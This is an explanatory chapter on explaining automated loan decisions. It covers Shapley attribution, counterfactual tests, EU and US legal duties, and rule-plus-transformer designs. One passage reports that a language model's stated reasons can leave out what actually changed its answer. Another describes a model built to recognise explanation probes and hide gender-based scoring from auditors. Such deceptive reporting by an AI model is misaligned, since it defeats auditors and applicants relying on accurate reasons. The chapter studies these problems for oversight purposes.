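1. IF debt payments exceed 40% of income AND the applicant missed a payment in the last year THEN refuse.
2. ELSE approve.

The rule trace shows that Rule 1 fired on both facts. Eva can check whether they are true, and because the rule joins them with AND, she knows that the bank would have approved the loan if either had been false. With a longer list of rules, the bank might still refuse her under another rule after she fixed the problem.

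Now suppose the bank uses a learned model that predicts the risk that an applicant won't repay, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%:

| Debt payments | Missed a payment | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 5% |
| High | No | 20% |
| Low | Yes | 15% |
| High | Yes | 60% |

This model makes the same decisions as the two rules. To explain Eva's 60%, the bank could use *feature attribution*, which divides a prediction among the inputs. A common method uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. The method starts with a reference applicant, here one with low debt and no missed payment, and replaces the facts one at a time with Eva's:

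- If her debt comes first, the risk rises from 5% to 20%, and the missed payment then raises it to 60%. Debt adds 15 points and the missed payment adds 40.
- If the missed payment comes first, the risk rises from 5% to 15%, and debt then raises it to 60%. The missed payment adds 10 points and debt adds 45.

The Shapley value of a fact is its average contribution over all the possible orders. Debt gets (15 + 45)/2 = 30 points and the missed payment gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25. Together they account for the whole difference of 55 points between Eva and the reference applicant. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

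φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only those features have the applicant's values. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, for example that a feature that never changes the result gets zero. With 30 features there are about a billion sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

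The calculation correctly shows that both facts raised Eva's risk, but it doesn't show how they work together. According to the table, fixing either problem would be enough, but Eva might think from the calculation that she has to fix both. Subtracting the 25 points for the missed payment from 60% leaves 35%, and subtracting the 30 points for debt instead leaves 30%, both of which are still too high.

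The values also depend on the reference applicant. Compared with somebody who has high debt but no missed payment, Eva's debt contributes nothing and her missed payment contributes 40 points. Both calculations are right, but they compare Eva with different applicants.

Finally, the bank could give Eva's application to a language model, which might refuse it and write, "Your debt payments are too high for your income." This reason is easy to understand and might be true, but by itself it shows only that the model produced a plausible reason. The tests with hints showed that a stated reason can leave out something that changed the answer.

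The bank can test the stated reason by resubmitting the application with lower debt, several times if necessary, since a language model's answer can vary from run to run. Such *counterfactual* tests also work for the rules and the risk model, and they probably give Eva the most useful information. But they only cover the changes somebody thinks to try. If her postcode also counted against her, changing only her debt would not reveal it.

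### When attributions disagree or mislead

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME and one based on Shapley values, on several kinds of data. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and even about whether a feature had raised or lowered a prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their own work but had no principled way to resolve them, and many chose the method they preferred. A bank whose methods disagreed could likewise choose the explanation it liked best.

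A bank could also deliberately deceive an auditor. LIME and common ways to estimate Shapley values feed a model many altered inputs, some of which combine facts in ways that real applications never do. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can learn to recognize these artificial inputs. They built a model that scored real credit applicants by gender but scored the artificial ones by a harmless feature. The explanations then often ranked the harmless feature as most important, especially with LIME.

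Blair Bilodeau and colleagues found a more general limit in 2024. They studied attribution methods whose values add up to the prediction's difference from a reference, as Shapley values do, and which also treat sums of models consistently. If the models are flexible enough, someone using these values to judge whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction can do no better than random guessing. A method can assign a feature the same value in two models that respond to that increase in opposite ways. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. Eva wants to know what would change the decision, so this favors counterfactual tests.

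Attribution is even harder for a language model that reads a whole application letter, because its inputs are tokens. Removing "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the claim instead of leaving the fact out.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this means in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain the assessment.

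The court decided that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. *datenschutz notizen's ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, which quotes the judgment, adds that the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

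The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, these include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. Article 13 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires such a system to be transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as Eva's bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. But the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". These requirements are closer to a doctor's needs than an applicant's.

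Article 86 lets a person affected by a deployer's decision ask for an explanation if the decision was based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR remains important for credit.

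In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the Act through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on a list of sensitive uses called Annex III, which includes credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general starting date stayed in August 2026. But the right in Article 86 applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and that classification now takes effect in December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect until then.

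The Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Rule-based systems don't get a general exemption. The Omnibus's list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems includes "expert systems" alongside generative AI.

### American law

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must generally send the applicant an *adverse-action notice* that gives specific reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets this requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason,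 though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes a provision that rules out vaguer reasons, such as failing to meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score.

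The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed or with the average for all applicants. Suppose Eva gets 20 points for debt and 15 for length of residence. People who barely passed average 25 points for each, so her larger shortfall is in length of residence. All applicants average 35 for debt and 27 for length of residence, so by that comparison her larger shortfall is in debt. As with Shapley values, the choice of reference changes the result, and when a score has many factors, that choice can determine which ones appear in the notice.

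In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars about these duties and AI. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the agency stated in the first that lenders using complex algorithms must still provide the notices. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

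The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation. Under the regulation's notes on the sample forms, as published by the CFPB, a lender still can't just check the closest reason on the list if it wasn't the factor actually used. The agency revised Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* concerns statements of reasons. One of the three does matter to auditors, because the regulation no longer treats a practice as discriminatory just because it has worse effects on a protected group. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that the revision took effect on 21 July 2026 while a lawsuit against it continued.

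States can add their own requirements. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules Colorado has adopted on automated decisions also cover existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

### Does the law require an account of the computation?

None of these laws explicitly requires an account of a model's internal computation, so they don't prohibit transformers just because nobody can explain that computation. A bank, for example, doesn't have to identify circuits or explain individual weights. The European court's ruling suggests that a full technical description would be a poor explanation anyway.

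The European court requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", and the American commentary requires it to give the factors "actually considered or scored". A plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision would meet neither standard. This is a problem for a bank that sends applicants a language model's reasons without checking them, since the bank can't tell from the text whether those reasons are accurate.

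The American standard is easiest to meet when a system has a short list of inputs, because the lender at least knows which factors the system could have scored. A transformer that reads an applicant's letter and bank statements has no such list. The name of a shop, a spelling mistake or the applicant's writing style could all affect its answer. A bank could give the transformer only a few named facts, but those facts would form a table of data, and readable models often do about as well as transformers on tables.

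Nobody has yet established exactly how much testing a language model would need to meet these standards. A counterfactual test can show that debt affected the result, but the court called such information only potentially appropriate, so it may not always be sufficient.

### Let a transformer read and rules decide

One way to avoid this problem is to use a transformer only to find facts in documents. In Eva's case, the transformer could read her bank statements and record that she missed a payment, and the two rules would then determine the outcome. The rule trace would be accurate, and every reason in the notice would come from a named condition.

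Alex Goodell and colleagues tested a similar division of work in medicine in 2025. They gave language models descriptions of patients and had them do 48 kinds of medical calculation, including scores that doctors use to estimate risks. A GPT-based model got 64% of its answers wrong when it worked alone, but 4.8% when it could pass the facts to ordinary programs written for each calculation. For a model based on Meta's Llama, the error rate fell from 88% to 16%.

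The calculators apply fixed formulas, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's choice of calculator or the facts it entered. For example, one common score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, and adds two points for a previous stroke. If the model reads a note about a stroke the patient's mother had and records it as the patient's, the score will be two points too high, and the trace won't show why the model misread the note.

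This kind of error is at least easy to contest. Eva knows whether she missed a payment, and the bank can store the fact the model extracted next to the line of the statement it came from. She and the bank can compare the two without understanding the transformer.

The design works less well when a rule requires judgment. If the bank added the condition "the applicant has a credible plan to repay", a transformer would have to decide what counts as credible, so most of the decision would again take place inside the model. The trace would show only that the condition was false. The design therefore suits facts that a person can check against a document, which are also the ones that rules handle best.

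### Let a transformer search and a program check

A transformer can also produce an answer that a separate program verifies. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A transformer suggests the next steps, and a search program explores the promising ones. Lean then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The core of this checker is a fairly small program written by people.

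In 2024, DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It solved three, including the hardest, which only five of the more than 600 contestants solved. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, the level of a silver medal, but some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

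The search remains opaque because a finished proof doesn't show why the transformer tried one step rather than another. Neither program solved the two remaining problems, and the failed search provides no simple explanation.

The checker also can't tell whether the formal statement means what people intended. For the competition, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. The same issue arises with software. If a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

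A bank could use this approach before it decides any case. A transformer could write a lending program, people could review the rules, and a checker could prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The finished program would run without the transformer and keep an ordinary rule trace. This might ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because people would review the rules instead of writing each one. The checker could prove that the program follows the bank's policy, but not that the policy is right, because nobody has a formal definition of a creditworthy applicant.

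### Can testing replace explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors trust such drugs because trials and experience show that they help. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reliably justify individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead.

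A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading of their X-rays by two radiologists or to a reading supported by a neural network. In results published in 2025, the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die, but the trial is much better evidence for using the system than a heat map for each X-ray would be.

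Test results may not carry over to a new place, though. In 2021, at a hospital system in Michigan, Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Given a random pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the program assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, whereas its developer had reported 76–83%. At the alert level that the hospital used, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The program was a fairly simple statistical model, not a transformer, so simpler models can have this problem too.

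Small groups are also hard to test. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without an error, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 30 of those tests involved patients with a rare disease, the error rate for them could still be as high as about 10%.

Explanations can also reveal mistakes that would pass ordinary tests. The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia would have looked accurate when tested on more records from the same hospitals, but people who read the rule could see that it was dangerous.

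The argument from reliability is weaker for loans than for medical screening. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but it rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have. It can therefore measure its mistaken approvals much better than its mistaken refusals.

A bank that decides 100,000 applications with 99% accuracy still gets about 1,000 wrong. The overall accuracy doesn't help those applicants show that their own cases were among the mistakes. Neither the GDPR ruling nor the American notice rules let a lender give its accuracy rate in place of the reasons for its decision on an application.
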